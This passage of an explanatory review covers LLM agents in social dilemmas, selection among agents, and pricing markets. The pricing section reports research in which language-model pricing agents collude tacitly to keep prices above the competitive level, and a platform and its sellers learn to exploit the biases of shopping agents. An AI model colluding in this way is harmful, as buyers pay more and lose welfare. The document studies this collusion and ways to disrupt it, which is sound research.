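Within a group, the agent that pays least ends up with the most, because all six face the same pool and the same risk. If the whole population is a single group of six, an agent whose missed payment causes the group to miss its target still does better than the other five. Qwen3-235B therefore spread the most. At a 90% risk, groups selected this way would reach the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% if users picked their models at random.

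In a population of 30 that regroups at random, users can also copy agents from successful groups. When they did, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite spread most at moderate and high risk, while Qwen3-235B still spread most at low risk. These results held in several checks, but the model that spread most could change if users gave payoffs little weight or if one of the models was unavailable.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to describe a strategy in words and then turn it into code, so that the games could run without consulting a model in every round. Half the prompts asked for a collective attitude and half for a selfish one. With 512 strategies for each combination of model, attitude and game, the researchers could run groups of up to 256 agents.

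The models interpreted these attitudes differently. In the public goods game, groups that used only Gemini's selfish strategies still did well, while groups that used only GPT's did almost as badly as possible.

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of users with higher payoffs. The table shows welfare on a scale from 0%, the worst possible total, to 100%, the best.

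| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Avoiding a disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues think collective users survived in small groups because some of those groups happened to contain only collective agents and did very well. But larger groups also made the public goods game a harsher dilemma, since a contributor got back half of each unit contributed in a group of 4 and only about 3% in a group of 64.

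Smaller populations hurt cooperation in Huynh and colleagues' simulation, which kept groups at six, while smaller groups helped cooperation in Willis and colleagues' simulation, which kept the population at 512. In both simulations, cooperative agents did best when users could compare many small groups.

Selection can also favour cooperation if the rules reward it. Tewolde and colleagues calculated the share of the possible gain from cooperation that six models would achieve before and after users moved to the more successful ones. With no special arrangement, the share fell from 7% to 2%. It rose from 59% to 99% when the same partners met repeatedly, and from 80% to almost 100% with contracts. It rose from 70% to 100% when agents could delegate their choice to a mediator, which follows a published plan that can depend on how many others delegate. The conditions under which agents meet may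 therefore matter more in the long run than how cooperative they are at first.

### Sellers that cooperate against buyers

In the cases so far, the agents' choices affected only members of the group. When those choices also affect outsiders, cooperation within the group can make society worse off.

Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs 1 to make. Ten buyers each want one unit, which is worth 10 to the first buyer, 9 to the second, and so on down to 1. If competition drives the price down to 1, the sellers make no profit and the buyers gain 45 in total. If both sellers charge 6, only five buyers pay it, so the sellers together make 25 and the buyers gain 10. Total welfare drops from 45 to 35 because the other five buyers miss out on the 10 they would have gained at a price of 1.

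For the sellers alone, this is a social dilemma. Either could undercut the other slightly and take nearly all of the 25 instead of 12.5. But if undercutting sets off a permanent price war, a high price is an equilibrium as long as the next round counts at least half as much as the current one. The same condition applies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so whatever helps agents cooperate there can help sellers exploit their customers.

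*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes how Fish and colleagues set out to test whether pricing agents built on language models would reach prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Reinforcement learners had already done so in simulated markets. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports earlier findings that language-model agents also collude under differently worded prompts, and possibly sooner than reinforcement learners. It adds that collusion is harder to sustain when sellers differ in patience. In the example above, a seller that gave the next round a weight of only 0.4 would undercut, however patient its rival was.

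A human seller can also disrupt collusion among AI agents. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) analysed a market where N sellers repeatedly set prices between 0 and 1, production is free and the lowest price wins every sale. The AI agents play an equilibrium that may keep the price at 1. Then one seller that was earning no more than the median profit replaces its agent with a simple rule that keeps its regret low.

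Collina and colleagues proved that the average price then falls to at most about (1 + ln N)/N. That is 0.33 with ten sellers and 0.06 with a hundred, but 0.85 with two, so buyers get little protection where there are few sellers. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. In a large market, a typical seller gets only a small part of the total profit.
2. At equilibrium, it can't gain much by switching to another strategy, including the simple rule.
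3. A seller with low regret nevertheless captures a substantial share of what buyers pay, however many rivals it has.
4. Since its own profit is still small, the total that buyers pay must have fallen.

The argument assumes the other agents keep their original strategies. If they can adapt to the seller that switched, the price may stay high no matter how many sellers there are.

### Agents in real markets

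Evidence from real markets is much scarcer than evidence from games. Collina and colleagues cite several studies that link pricing algorithms to higher prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) notes that automatic repricing is common on Amazon Marketplace, so much of the competition there is between programs. It also describes collusion without agreement, in which a platform and its sellers separately learn to exploit the biases of shopping agents. But most of this evidence concerns older algorithms or simulations. In March 2026, *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* described pricing by language models as too recent for large-scale public data to exist. Researchers continue to build simulated markets such as *BazaarBench* (2026), where 100 agents trade on their users' behalf for 30 simulated days.

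Anthropic's *Project Deal* describes a small, friendly market in which copies of Claude bought and sold employees' real belongings for a week in December 2025. Each agent had $100 to spend, and together they closed 186 deals, including sales of a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls. VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* gives the total as more than $4,000 among 69 employees.

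Voluntary trade of this kind suits self-interested agents best, and it doesn't test whether they would overuse a shared resource. It did show that some owners may do better than others. Agents running on the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, earned $2.68 more per item as sellers and paid $2.45 less as buyers than agents on Claude Haiku 4.5. The people with weaker agents didn't clearly notice. A measure of total welfare would miss this difference, because a price only moves money between buyer and seller.

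A case closer to the tragedy of the commons involves crawlers, programs that collect text for training language models. These programs needn't be built on language models themselves. Willis and colleagues cite reports that crawlers competing to download data from small code-hosting websites sent so much traffic that some of the sites went down.
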